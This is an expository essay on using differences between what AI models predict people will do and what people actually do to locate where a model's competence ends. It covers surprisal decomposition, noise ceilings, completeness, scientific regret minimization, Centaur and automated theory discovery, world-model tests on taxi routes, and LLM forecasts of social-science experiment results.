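# Using real human deviations from a model's predictions to map where its competence ends

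## What a human deviation is and what it could reveal

A human deviation is a difference between what a model predicted a person would do, explicitly or implicitly, and what the person did. Many AI systems make such predictions. The prediction is explicit when a car's software forecasts a pedestrian's path or a language model answers a survey in place of a respondent. It is implicit when a chatbot gives an answer and moves on, which in effect assumes that the user will accept it. Deviations might show where a model's understanding fails, including in situations its developers never thought to test. But people also do unexpected things for several reasons unrelated to the model's understanding.

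In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play airline or shop customers talking to an AI customer-service agent, then gave language models the same role and tasks. In one airline task, the agent pulled up the wrong trip. GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologized for not knowing the right booking code and told the agent to add three bags to the booking anyway. The human customer answered "No" and then, twice, "Wrong reservation".

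GPT-4o is the behavior model here, meaning all or part of an AI system that assigns probabilities to what people will do. Its predictions come from a world model, an internal picture of how the subject matter works, such as how bookings work and what customers want. The refusal is the deviation, and it may mark a point on GPT-4o's competence boundary, the line between the kinds of case a model handles reliably and those it doesn't, since the simulated customer was far too accommodating about a blunder. We can't be sure from the transcript alone. The human customer had typed in both of the booking codes that came up, so some of the confusion may have started there, and Zhou and colleagues picked the exchange to illustrate a pattern rather than at random.

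### Three forms of deviation

A *failed prediction* occurs when a person does something other than what a model predicted. If the model assigns probabilities, the usual measure of the deviation's size is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to what the person did. With logarithms to base 2, an action assigned a probability of 50% has a surprisal of 1 bit, and an action assigned 1% has about 6.6 bits.

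In a *correction or override*, the model recommends something and the person does not go along with it. The model makes no statement about the person, but the system is designed on the assumption that they will follow the recommendation. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied call workers at a child-maltreatment hotline who saw a computed risk score for each call. As one would hope, the workers followed the tool less often when the score on the screen was wrong, even though an override needed a supervisor's approval.

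In a *split forecast*, a person and a model make different predictions about the same event, as when a doctor and an algorithm assess the same patient differently. This counts as a deviation only if we assume that an informed person would agree with a sound model. Split forecasts are useful in practice because people can often check later which prediction was better.

### What can cause one

Suppose a shop's chatbot offers a customer store credit for a broken kettle because it predicts she will accept, and she refuses. Her refusal has at least seven possible explanations.

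| Cause | In the kettle case | Failure of competence? |
|---|---|---|
| Human variation | Of 100 customers in her position, 70 accept and 30 refuse. She is one of the 30. | No, if the model put acceptance near 70% |
| Facts the model did not have | She is moving abroad and could never spend the credit. | Not of its reasoning, but a limit of the system |
| Wrong picture of people's beliefs or aims | The credit is worth more than a cash refund, and the model assumes that customers take the larger sum. She prefers cash. | Yes |
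| Wrong picture of the world | The model treats the warranty as expired. It has a month to run, and she knows it. | Yes |
| Human error | She misreads the offer as a bill. | No, unless many people misread it the same way |
| Recording error | She clicked "accept" and the log stored a refusal. | No |
| Reaction to the prediction | The chatbot tells her that most customers accept, and she refuses out of annoyance. | Only if the model could have allowed for it |

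Human variation means differences in what people do in the same described situation, which no model given only that description can predict. The model can only be expected to be calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Researchers have studied variation closely in data labeling, where several people judge the same item. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) reserves the term for plausible differences and counts attention slips as errors. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites a finding that people disagreed on over 30% of the examples in two datasets of preferences between chatbot answers, and that labeling error alone explained fewer than a quarter of those disagreements. According to *VariErr NLI* (2024), the field had neither a theory nor a workable procedure for telling error from variation.

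Slips are common too, though people catch most of them. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) examined 144 records of people thinking aloud while they played puzzle games whose rules they had to discover. In 136 instances the input differed from what the player meant to do, and players corrected 134 of these. Players also accepted 15 wrong conclusions about the rules and later revised 11 of them. A log that kept only the first attempt at each action would therefore contain more than a hundred apparent deviations that the players corrected.

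Missing facts are harder to classify. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) describes an automated car that learned to drive in a simulator without emergency vehicles. Its software cannot distinguish a street with an ambulance from one without, so it drives on where a person would pull over. More practice in the same simulator cannot help. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) calls such cases algorithmically indistinguishable and finds that human judgment can improve predictions on specific cases even where the algorithm beats people on average.

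*Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) describes a test of whether an expert has information that the algorithm lacks. The test pairs cases that look alike to the algorithm, swaps the expert's forecasts within the pairs, and checks whether accuracy drops. If it does not, the forecasts reflected nothing beyond the recorded data. In one of the paper's toy examples, the expert has extra information but still makes much larger errors than the algorithm, because the forecasts move in the right direction but are on the wrong scale. So a person can be less accurate than the model overall and still have information that could improve it. For a map of competence, it makes sense to count missing facts as a boundary of the system, and to note that the remedy is another sensor or another question on the form, not better reasoning.

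People also react to predictions. In an example from the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), drivers take the route predicted to be fastest and cause a traffic jam on it. The economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded that such reactions invalidated economic forecasts. Three later scholars replied, as *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts, that if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast equals the outcome it causes.

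People's reaction to a prediction is not automatically beyond a model's competence. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) gives a formula for an election forecast that affects turnout. If a candidate would win with probability *p* without the forecast's influence, and a forecaster announces *q*, the chance of winning becomes ψ/2 + (1 − ψ)*p*, where ψ = 4(*q* − 0.5)². The nearer the announcement is to certainty, the more of the favorite's voters stay home. When *p* is 80%, announcing 95% lowers the real chance to about 56%, and even announcing 80% lowers it to 69%. Announcing 73.4% is accurate, because the real chance then becomes 73.4%. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that accurate predictions are always achievable, however predictions influence the data, though they are often undesirable.

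### The best action and the usual action

Whether a deviation counts against a model also depends on what the model was predicting. A chess program, for example, can be built to find the best move or to predict the move a person will play. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) tested how often strong chess programs pick the move a human played. Stockfish, then the computer champion, matched 33–41% of human moves, and Leela, which learned by playing against itself, matched at most 46%. The paper's own program, Maia, adapts Leela's kind of network to learn from human games, and it matched more than 52%. Making Maia search ahead through possible continuations, which strong play depends on, lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. Maia also predicted people's blunders better than the strong engines did, so human error is partly predictable,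 and a model of human behavior that ignores it is incomplete.

Better networks have not closed the gap between predicting human moves and playing strong chess. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) used a single design for both, but each required its own training. The design predicts human moves with 57.1% accuracy, the best result so far, and in a version of Leela built for strength it has beaten Stockfish in major tournaments. A club player who departs from Stockfish's choice has probably played a weaker move, so the departure doesn't count against Stockfish. Players depart from the human-move predictor's choice in about 43% of positions. Such a departure may show that the program models players incompletely, or it may be ordinary variation, but it is not evidence that the program misunderstands chess.

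Language models tend to confuse what people will choose with what they rationally should choose. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict which of two gambles people would take, on 9,831 problems with known human answers. The textbook choice is the gamble with the higher expected value, the sum of each payoff times its probability. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated 0.94 with the textbook choice, while people's actual choices correlated 0.48 with it.

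GPT-4o dates from 2024, but newer models show the same lean. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) reports it for stock ordering and demand forecasting, and *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) cites recent findings that more capable models move further toward the game-theoretic answer and away from what people do.

In some settings, the best action depends on what people usually do. *BehaviorBench* (2026) treats predicting a person and choosing well as distinct tasks, and tests choosing with a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and the one closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If everyone picked at random, the average would be about 50 and the best pick about 33. If everyone reasoned that far and picked 33, the best pick would be 22, and repeating this reasoning leads to 0. Against a real group that averages 33, though,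 22 beats 0, so a model that plays 0 does the mathematics correctly but mispredicts the other players.

### The test that deviations have to pass

Deviations alone do not reveal their causes. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) compares a model trained on experts' decisions with one trained on recorded outcomes. Where the two models disagree, the experts may have decided badly, or they may have decided well for reasons that the outcome data do not capture. Records of past cases are not enough to determine which.

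To tell whether the person or the model was right, we need an arbiter, meaning independent evidence such as a later outcome or a checked answer. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019) uses an adjudicated grade for each medical case as the arbiter. It measures the doctors' error on a case as the share of doctors who differ from that grade, and the algorithm's error as a probability of differing from it. These two measures show who tends to be wrong on each case.

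An arbiter can also measure the wrong thing. In the 2021 hotline analysis of 46,544 calls, the outcome model was trained to predict whether the authorities would remove the child from the home within two years. Judged by removals, the model of the call workers' decisions did much worse than the outcome model. It did substantially better when judged by whether a social worker found the report substantiated or whether the family received services, so the same disagreements counted for or against the workers depending on the arbiter.

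The standard for every kind of evidence is then this. Deviations map a competence boundary only if the regions they flag, meaning kinds of case and not single cases, are regions where the model also fails by an independent arbiter. Two errors are possible. A false alarm is a deviation where the model was sound, and a miss is a model failure that produced no deviation. Here are invented figures for 1,000 cases:

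| | Model failed, by the arbiter | Model was sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person deviated | 60 | 180 (false alarms) | 240 |
| Person did not deviate | 40 (misses) | 720 | 760 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The model failed here in 25% of the cases with a deviation and in about 5% of the cases without one, so a developer could use deviations to decide where to look first. But three out of four deviations are false alarms, so they would be a poor basis for retraining the model to copy whatever people did.

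Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out that even an expert demonstrator's deviation can be a false alarm, because two different actions can both be acceptable. They found direct corrections more informative than mere differences because a correction shows that the model's own action was unacceptable. *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (2021) estimates the blind spots and the noise in the recorded actions together, so a stray mismatch need not be treated as a blind spot. Neither approach protects against people who deviate on purpose to mislead the developer.

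Misses are more troubling because nothing draws attention to them. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) examined networks trained on taxi routes through New York. One trained on shortest routes completed 99% of its trips without interference. When the experimenters replaced 1% of its steps with the legal move it ranked lowest, it completed 66%, and when they replaced 10%, it completed only 6%. Its internal map of the city was faulty, and drivers who kept to the usual routes would never have exposed the faults. In a later version of the test, *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), a model forced to detour at up to three-quarters of its steps still reached the goal on 63.6% of rides but made an illegal move on 25.6%. Agreement between a model and people is also weak evidence, because matching choices do not show that the same mechanism produced them (*Do LLMs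 Choose Like Humans?*, 2026).

The table also leaves out every case that nobody observed. Coverage is the share of a model's cases that have both a human action and an arbiter's verdict. It is rarely complete, and the missing cases are not random. At the hotline, outcomes exist only for the calls that workers chose to investigate. In the blind-spot experiments, some demonstrations never included the situations where the agent would have made important errors. Suppose the model in the table also handled 500 cases outside the record and failed in 150 of them. Deviations would then have revealed 60 of 250 failures, or 24%, rather than the 60% calculated from the table.

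## Separating model error from human variation

A count of deviations mixes up how much people vary with how wrong the model is. An identity from information theory separates the two. For a described situation, let *p* be the share of people who take each action and *q* the probability that the model assigned to it. The model's expected surprisal, averaged over people, is

−Σ *p* ln *q* = −Σ *p* ln *p* + Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*),

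where Σ means a sum over the possible actions. The quantity −Σ *p* ln *p* is the entropy of human behavior, which is the average surprisal that even a perfect model would have. The quantity Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*) is the divergence of the model from human behavior. It is zero if the model's probabilities are right and positive otherwise, so only this part counts against the model.

Suppose a shop's chatbot predicts how many customers will accept each of three kinds of offer. The figures are invented. The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat (about 1.44 bits).

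| Offer | Customers who accept | Chatbot's prediction | Expected surprisal | Part due to variation | Part due to model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store credit | 60% | 80% | 0.778 | 0.673 | 0.105 |
| Repair | 50% | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Refund | 95% | 80% | 0.292 | 0.199 | 0.094 |

Raw surprisal wrongly ranks repairs above refunds, even though the repair prediction is perfect and the refund prediction is 15 percentage points too low. Even for store credit, correcting the prediction would remove only 0.105 of the 0.778 nats.

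Squared error splits in the same way. If an acceptance counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, the expected squared error is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)², where *p* and *q* now refer to acceptance alone. Store credit scores 0.24 + 0.04, repairs 0.25 + 0 and refunds 0.0475 + 0.0225, so repairs again have a higher raw total than refunds. The refund error is nearly as large as the store-credit error by divergence but only about half as large by squared error, because surprisal penalizes the same gap more heavily near 0% or 100%.

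The refund prediction is wrong because people deviate from it too rarely, with only 5% of customers refusing when the chatbot predicted 20%. A developer who collected surprising refusals would find few of them and see no sign of a problem. A better check compares the actual average surprisal with the average that the model's own probabilities imply, which is 0.500 nats for any 80% prediction. The actual average is well above 0.500 nats for store credit and well below it for refunds. But this check can't detect errors in a 50% prediction, because its surprisal is 0.693 nats whatever people do.

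All of this assumes that we know *p*, which describes a group rather than a person. Developers have to estimate it from a sample. With 100 customers, the standard error of the acceptance rate for store credit is about 5 percentage points, small enough to tell 60% from 80%. With five customers, even the repair prediction, which is perfect, would appear to diverge by about 0.12 nats on average, more than the real error on store credit.

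The more categories of case a developer tests, the more will look faulty by chance. If a developer tests 1,000 categories at the 5% significance level and the model is sound in all of them, about 50 will still look faulty. If the model is instead faulty in 20 categories and the test detects 80% of those, the developer would find about 16 real faults and 49 false ones. Retesting those categories on new people would leave about 13 real faults and two or three false ones. A much stricter threshold would also reduce the false faults, but it would miss more of the real ones unless the samples were larger.

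### Noise ceilings and completeness

A noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach from the same information, given how much people vary. For store credit, a predictor that always guesses "accept" is right 60% of the time, and no predictor can do better without knowing more about the customers. The chatbot also guesses "accept", so its accuracy is at the ceiling even though the probability it assigns to "accept" is off by 20 percentage points. Comparing a model with the ceiling is therefore more informative when the measure scores probabilities.

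Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, turned this idea into a single number. Completeness is the share of the achievable improvement over a naive guess that a model achieves:

completeness = (naive error − model error) / (naive error − lowest achievable error).

With surprisal as the error and 50% as the naive guess, the chatbot's refund prediction is about 81% complete. Its store-credit prediction is about −420% complete, because an overconfident 80% is worse than a coin flip and even the best prediction would be only slightly better than one. For repairs, the formula gives zero divided by zero because there is nothing to predict.

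In practice nobody knows the lowest achievable error, so Fudenberg and colleagues estimated it by table lookup. They grouped cases with identical recorded features, predicted the typical outcome in each group, and scored the predictions on data they had set aside. Prospect theory, a standard account of how people value gambles, was 95% complete, although its mean squared error of 67.38 looks large by itself. The best model of how people imitate random coin flips was only 24% complete.

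When a model is nearly complete but still makes large errors, the remaining deviations come from human variation or unrecorded facts, and only new information will help. When completeness is low, a better model could predict more accurately from the same information. Fudenberg and colleagues also found that a model's completeness depends on which experiments are in the data. A developer can use this by calculating completeness separately for each kind of case and treating those with low scores as candidates for the competence boundary.

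High completeness is common, at least in economics. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) reports that several papers found economic models nearly complete on their data, and concludes that the models miss no important regularities in those problems. But a sufficiently flexible model can come close to completeness on almost any data. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore pairs completeness with restrictiveness, which depends on how well a model can fit artificial datasets (*Theory as data compression*, 2026). A restrictive model fits most of them badly, so its success on real human data is more impressive.

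The ceiling also changes with the model's inputs, so a measured ceiling is best read as the limit for the current ones. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) argues that "irreducible" error is irreducible only for a given set of information, and that no one can know whether a model has reached the practical limit. If the chatbot's inputs showed that a customer was moving abroad, some of what looked like variation would become predictable.

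### Finding the errors that a better model would avoid

Table lookup needs many people to face exactly the same case, which seldom happens in deployed systems. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) developed a method for large datasets with many different cases. They tested it on a subset of the Moral Machine data, which had 15.2 million decisions between two groups of pedestrians. The Moral Machine is an online experiment in which people decide whom a self-driving car should kill when it cannot save everyone.

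The usual way to improve a model of behavior is to look at its largest residuals, the biggest gaps between its predictions and the data. This works badly in large datasets because the more distinct cases there are, the more of the largest residuals are due to chance. If the noise follows a bell curve, the largest of 100 random errors is typically about 2.7 standard deviations, and the largest of a million is about 5.

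In scientific regret minimization, researchers compare a simple model's predictions with those of a flexible model, which are smoother than the raw data. They train the flexible model, such as a neural network, on all the decisions and fit the simple, readable model to the same data. They list the cases where the two models differ most, look for a pattern, add it to the simple model and refit it. They stop when the simple model predicts about as well as the network, then test the new patterns on new participants. "Regret" here means avoidable error, so the simple model's mistakes count only where the network shows that the behavior was predictable.

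The reasoning is easy to state in symbols. Let *f* be the true pattern of behavior, *g* the simple model's prediction, *h* the network's prediction and σ² the noise in the data. On average, the squared gap between the data and the simple model is

(*f* − *g*)² + σ²,

and the squared gap between the network and the simple model is

(*f* − *g*)² + 2(*f* − *g*)(*h* − *f*) + (*h* − *f*)².

Agrawal and colleagues recommend using the network once the last two terms average less than σ². Roughly, the network's own errors have to be smaller than the noise it removes. Since *f* is unknown, they assumed this held once the network predicted decisions better than the simple model did. With little data, the network predicted worse than the simple model.

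The inequality can also hold when the network makes exactly the same mistake as the simple model. The two added terms then equal −(*f* − *g*)², which is less than σ², but the gap between the models is zero, so the mistake is missing from the list. Requiring the network to predict better overall makes this less likely, but it can still happen for particular kinds of case.

The Moral Machine results show why raw residuals mislead. In the dilemma with the largest residual, 99.4% of 649 people chose to let the car kill four humans, including a girl, and spare a dog and three cats. The simple model had predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. In the 44 comparable dilemmas, only 11.3% to 25.5% of people chose to kill the humans. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the outlier to noise, but chance would shift the share among 649 people by only a few percentage points, so a recording error seems more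 likely. The network had learned from similar dilemmas, and the outlier did not distort its prediction.

The list of gaps between the two models was more useful. The top entries were dilemmas in which the car would hit a human who was crossing illegally unless it swerved into an animal that was crossing legally. Most people chose to swerve. The simple model often predicted the opposite, because its penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally added up to more than the extra value it gave to a human. The researchers added a rule that favors humans over animals, and later added rules about age, sex and other contrasts. After four rounds, the simple model's accuracy had risen from 75.6% to 76.8%, the same as the network's. Table lookup reached 80.4%, but the researchers scored it on the data it came from, so the real ceiling is probably lower.

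A gain of 1.2 percentage points is small, and the stronger evidence comes from three preregistered experiments, whose predictions were published in advance. In choices between a human and a dog, participants saved criminals less often than other people in all 18 comparisons. The other two experiments tested how people assign blame when children cross illegally and when nobody knows whether a crossing is legal. In those two, 18 of 20 predictions held, including predictions of no difference. So deviations can reveal real gaps in a model of people once researchers have filtered out the noise and checked the result on new participants. But the filter needs a better predictor than the model being examined, and a developer whose model is already the best available does not have one.

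### Centaur and automated theory revision

Training a new reference predictor for each task takes a lot of data. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes a general one called Centaur. It is Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, trained further on 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. On people left out of its training data, Centaur's average surprisal was 0.44 nats per response, compared with 0.56 for established psychological models and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training.

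Centaur made regret minimization possible on a dataset of fewer than 100 participants. Participants chose the better of two products, each approved or rejected by four experts of known reliability. The researchers started with a rule that a language model had suggested: people pick the product with more approvals and use the most reliable expert only to break ties. In all the responses that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not, people had chosen the product with fewer approvals but the backing of a more reliable expert. The researchers therefore replaced the rule with a weighted mix of the two considerations. This improved the Akaike information criterion (AIC) from 181.7 to 71.7, close to Centaur's 72.5. Lower AIC scores are better, and each adjustable parameter adds a penalty.

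In the same year, Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025), in *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, used a language model to search for patterns. Their program compares Centaur with a simple model on every response and collects those where Centaur's surprisal is lower by at least 0.05 nats. It sends these responses and the simple model's code to Qwen3-32B, which writes a revised model, and the cycle repeats five times. Across 30 runs, the final models had an average AIC of about 81, and the best reached 71.7. The paper describes this as predicting behavior at the noise ceiling, but its benchmark is Centaur's score, which can't be the ceiling because the best model slightly beat it.

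Researchers dispute whether Centaur should be the reference. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that predicting someone's next choice from their earlier ones is much easier than producing a realistic series of choices. They used a game with two slot machines that swap their payout rates halfway through. A predictor that simply repeats the player's last choice is right on most turns but wrong at the swap, which is the moment of interest. Centaur predicted a simulated player's moves better than Llama did, but when it played by itself, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs not at all. Binz, Akata and colleagues had reported that in another task Centaur earned about as much as people and explored to a similar degree, but Namazova and colleagues found that, unlike people, it did not adjust its choices to the number of turns left.

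*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behavior without cognition and would probably fit any data with some statistical regularity. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) asks whether its results reflect cognition or merely what it learned from particular datasets. Regret minimization doesn't require a mechanism as long as the probabilities are right. A more serious problem is that Centaur sees a participant's previous answers and the simple model doesn't, so a gap between their predictions may mean only that the participant is consistent, not that the simple model lacks a rule.

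Another approach, posterior-predictive criticism, does not require a better predictor. A researcher fits a model to real data and uses it to simulate many datasets, then calculates a statistic, such as how often people repeat a choice, for the real data and each simulated dataset. If the real value is higher or lower than nearly all the simulated values, the model fails to reproduce that feature of the data. The simulations include the variation that the model predicts, so noisy behavior alone does not count as a model failure.

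Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation*, built a system called Auto-Psych around this check. In each round, one AI agent proposes eight statistics on which the current best model might fail. Another agent receives those on which the model's predictions and the human data differ at the 5% level, and writes new models. The system also designs and runs experiments with online participants. In one task, people judged which of two series of coin flips looked more random. They rarely picked a series of all heads or all tails, whatever the alternative. The best older theory predicted that they would be closer to indifferent when the alternative also had few switches between heads and tails.

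This design is prone to false alarms. If a model were correct and the eight tests were independent, about a third of rounds would still produce at least one significant result, as would 87% of complete five-round searches. As a safeguard, Auto-Psych keeps a new model only if it predicts well on data it was not fitted to. The researchers also ran a preregistered study in which 1,108 new people guessed which object a speaker meant. The winning models from only two of the three searches beat the best starting model.

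*Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoCog, which also compares simulated with real behavior and revises its theories. Its designers tested it on artificial data from known decision strategies, with some choices replaced by coin flips. When half the choices were random, the recovered theories predicted behavior about as well as without noise. When three-quarters were random, the squared error more than doubled. A language model also scored the theories' similarity to the true mechanism from 0 to 1. This score fell sooner, from 0.70 without noise to 0.60 with half the choices random and 0.53 with three-quarters. So human variation can hide why people behave as they do before it noticeably harms the predictions.

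AutoCog found that a one-point difference between expert ratings matters more to human participants when the ratings are low. In a preregistered follow-up, participants chose between a product that was ahead by 1 to 0 on one rating and a product that was ahead by, for example, 5 to 4 on another. They chose the first product 58% of the time, compared with the 50% predicted by a model that treats all points as equal. In a related test, raising all the ratings by the same amount shifted choices by only 2.9 percentage points, an effect that just reached significance.

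### Unusual aims or poor reasoning

Even when these methods show that a model mispredicts people in some kind of case, the developer still doesn't know whether the model is wrong about what people want or has overlooked a mistake they make. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behavior alone is not enough to tell which. They describe a person as a reward function, which scores outcomes by how much the person wants them, and a planner, which includes every bias and turns those wants into actions, which are all that observers see.

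The customer who refuses store credit for her broken kettle may dislike store credit and be choosing sensibly. She may want it and consistently do the opposite of what would get it. Or she may want nothing and refuse out of habit. We can extend each explanation to fit everything she ever does, so observing her more will not show which is right. Armstrong and Mindermann make this point even for an observer who can already predict a person's behavior perfectly.

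The paper's main result is that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do in such cases, doesn't break the tie. If we measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program, the account in which she wants nothing is among the simplest in any reasonable programming language. The account with both her wants and her planning reversed is about as simple as the true one, because reversing them adds very little code. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible account is more complex than the empty ones, since it has to specify many biases in detail. They leave that claim as a conjecture, but the result about reversed wants doesn't depend on it.

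The ambiguity is harmless for prediction, because all the accounts imply the same behavior. It becomes dangerous when a system acts on its idea of what people want. If we assume nothing about how rational people are, then whatever the system does, it will do at least half as badly as the worst case for some possible set of wants.

The replies to this result all rely on something besides behavior. The usual assumption is noisy rationality, which means that people choose better options more often, but not always. It explains much of the data, but if someone makes the same mistake repeatedly, a system that relies on it will infer that the person wanted the result. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work that instead estimates people's preferences together with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning. Other work tries to learn the planner itself, starting by assuming it is close to noisily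 rational.

A system could also learn from how people judge one another. People regularly call each other irrational and often agree about it, so they must share some assumptions that the system could adopt. However, these judgments vary between cultures and even with the order of the questions. In factual matters, an arbiter can often settle who is right. If the customer refuses because she thinks her warranty is still valid, the purchase date shows whether she is mistaken. No comparable record shows whether she is wrong to prefer cash, so mistakes are hardest to identify in matters of taste and value.

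### Good predictions with a faulty map

The taxi-route networks showed that a model can produce very few deviations and still misrepresent its subject. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, the study that tested those networks, gives another example using a simplified version of Connect Four, in which players drop disks into seven columns that each hold 1,000 disks. A program that has no model of the game and picks a column at random, ignoring the board, will still make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

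The study's route models likewise chose a legal next turn almost 100% of the time, so the researchers designed stricter tests. A model with a correct map should allow the same continuations after any two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. If two routes lead to different places, it should find the continuations that are possible from only one of them. The table gives scores on these tests, where 1 is perfect. Its last column comes from *World Modeling in Transformers*, which counted the intersections that researchers could identify from the models' internal activity with at least 90% accuracy.

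| Routes in training | Treats the same place alike | Tells different places apart | Intersections identifiable inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.20 | 12.7% |
| Near-shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 17.1% |
| Random wandering | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99.6% |

The original researchers also reconstructed a map from the wandering model's routes. It had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. When they inserted random errors into correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan, so random errors alone could not explain these features. They concluded that the model's internal map was incoherent.

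That conclusion was wrong for the wandering model. *World Modeling in Transformers* found an accurate map inside it, including the streets that connect the intersections. The model sometimes lost its place on the map because its internal signals for different intersections overlap and can interfere. Strengthening the signal for the correct position raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%. The models that learned from efficient routes had a sense of the direction to the destination but only a poor map, so the original diagnosis holds for them. Strange behavior alone therefore does not show whether a model has a poor map or is using an accurate one badly.

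The later work also located a competence boundary quite precisely. The wandering model's position signal became much weaker when the model had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. This situation made up 0.1% of the cases in its ordinary data and 5.4% in the stress test. A record of illegal turns would miss many of the moments when the model lost track of its position, because it stores intersections with the same legal turns close together. When it confuses two of them, its next turn is usually still legal.

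## Experiments that compare predicted and actual participants

The most direct way to find where a behavior model fails is to give it a question that many people have already answered. With 500 respondents, the standard error of a percentage is at most about 2 points, so sampling variation can't explain a 20-point gap between the predicted share and the actual one. The human answers are also the right standard for judging the prediction, because the model's whole task was to predict them. These experiments can therefore show fairly conclusively that a model was wrong, but they can map the boundary of its competence only if the errors cluster in kinds of cases that a developer could recognize in advance.

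Some researchers ask a language model to answer a survey as one respondent or to estimate the percentage of a group that would give each answer. Others ask it to predict a treatment effect, which is the difference in average response between people who received a message, payment or service and people who did not. Studies measure effects in different units, so researchers often convert them to standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely people's responses spread. Researchers commonly call 0.2 SD a small effect.

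### Predicted and actual treatment effects

The best-known success is *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt, Ghezae and Willer, *Nature*, 2026). The study used 70 preregistered survey experiments with 469 effects and 119,330 participants from nationally representative US samples. GPT-4 read the experimental materials and a demographic profile, then answered as a person with that profile. The researchers repeated this for many profiles and compared the average answers between conditions, as they would with human participants.

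The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) had given some early evidence of this by having models forecast one large study of emotions and gender. GPT-4's forecasts correlated 0.89 with the results and those of 119 experts correlated 0.87, but GPT-3.5's correlated only 0.07.

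In the *Nature* study, the correlations were lower in a second archive of 15 megastudies, which test many treatments at once, though still comparable to those of experts. GPT-4 also systematically predicted effects that were too large, an error that correlation can't detect because doubling every prediction leaves the correlation unchanged. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, reanalyzed the 156 comparisons in the main archive for which the original researchers had stated a hypothesis. GPT-4's squared error was only 10% lower than that of always predicting zero, but 66% lower when they shrank all the predictions by a factor estimated from the other studies. So a large part of the error was a general exaggeration, which is easy to correct and reveals little about which kinds of case GPT-4 handles badly.

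Newer models can predict an experiment's results directly, without role-playing its participants. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave six models the plans that economists had filed before running their experiments and asked for the size of each effect. Her main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers whose results first appeared in 2026. The table covers the 862 questions from 21 papers released since May, the only ones on which she could fairly test GPT-6 Astra. Errors are in squared standard deviations, and the last column uses the 538 questions for which she could subtract the sampling error in the human results.

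| Forecaster | Mean squared error | After subtracting sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 | 0.015 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.023 | 0.015 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.023 | 0.015 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.023 | 0.016 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.024 | 0.016 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| Always zero | 0.040 | 0.038 |

Astra's squared error was 47% lower than that of always predicting zero. On the questions in the last column, sampling error in the human results accounted for nearly two-fifths of the remaining error.

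A few papers account for much of the remaining error. Astra's median error was 0.053 SD, but its average error was 0.098 SD, and leaving out the most influential paper lowers its squared error from 0.021 to 0.018. Mapping where a model's competence ends requires this sort of clustering, and the models could partly predict it. Each model gave ranges that it expected to contain the result 80% of the time. The ranges contained 75% to 83% of results for five of the six models, and 65% for GPT-5.1. Errors were generally larger where the ranges were wider. Vivalt also found that models tended to forecast studies with longer descriptions more accurately, which suggests that missing facts explain some of the failures.

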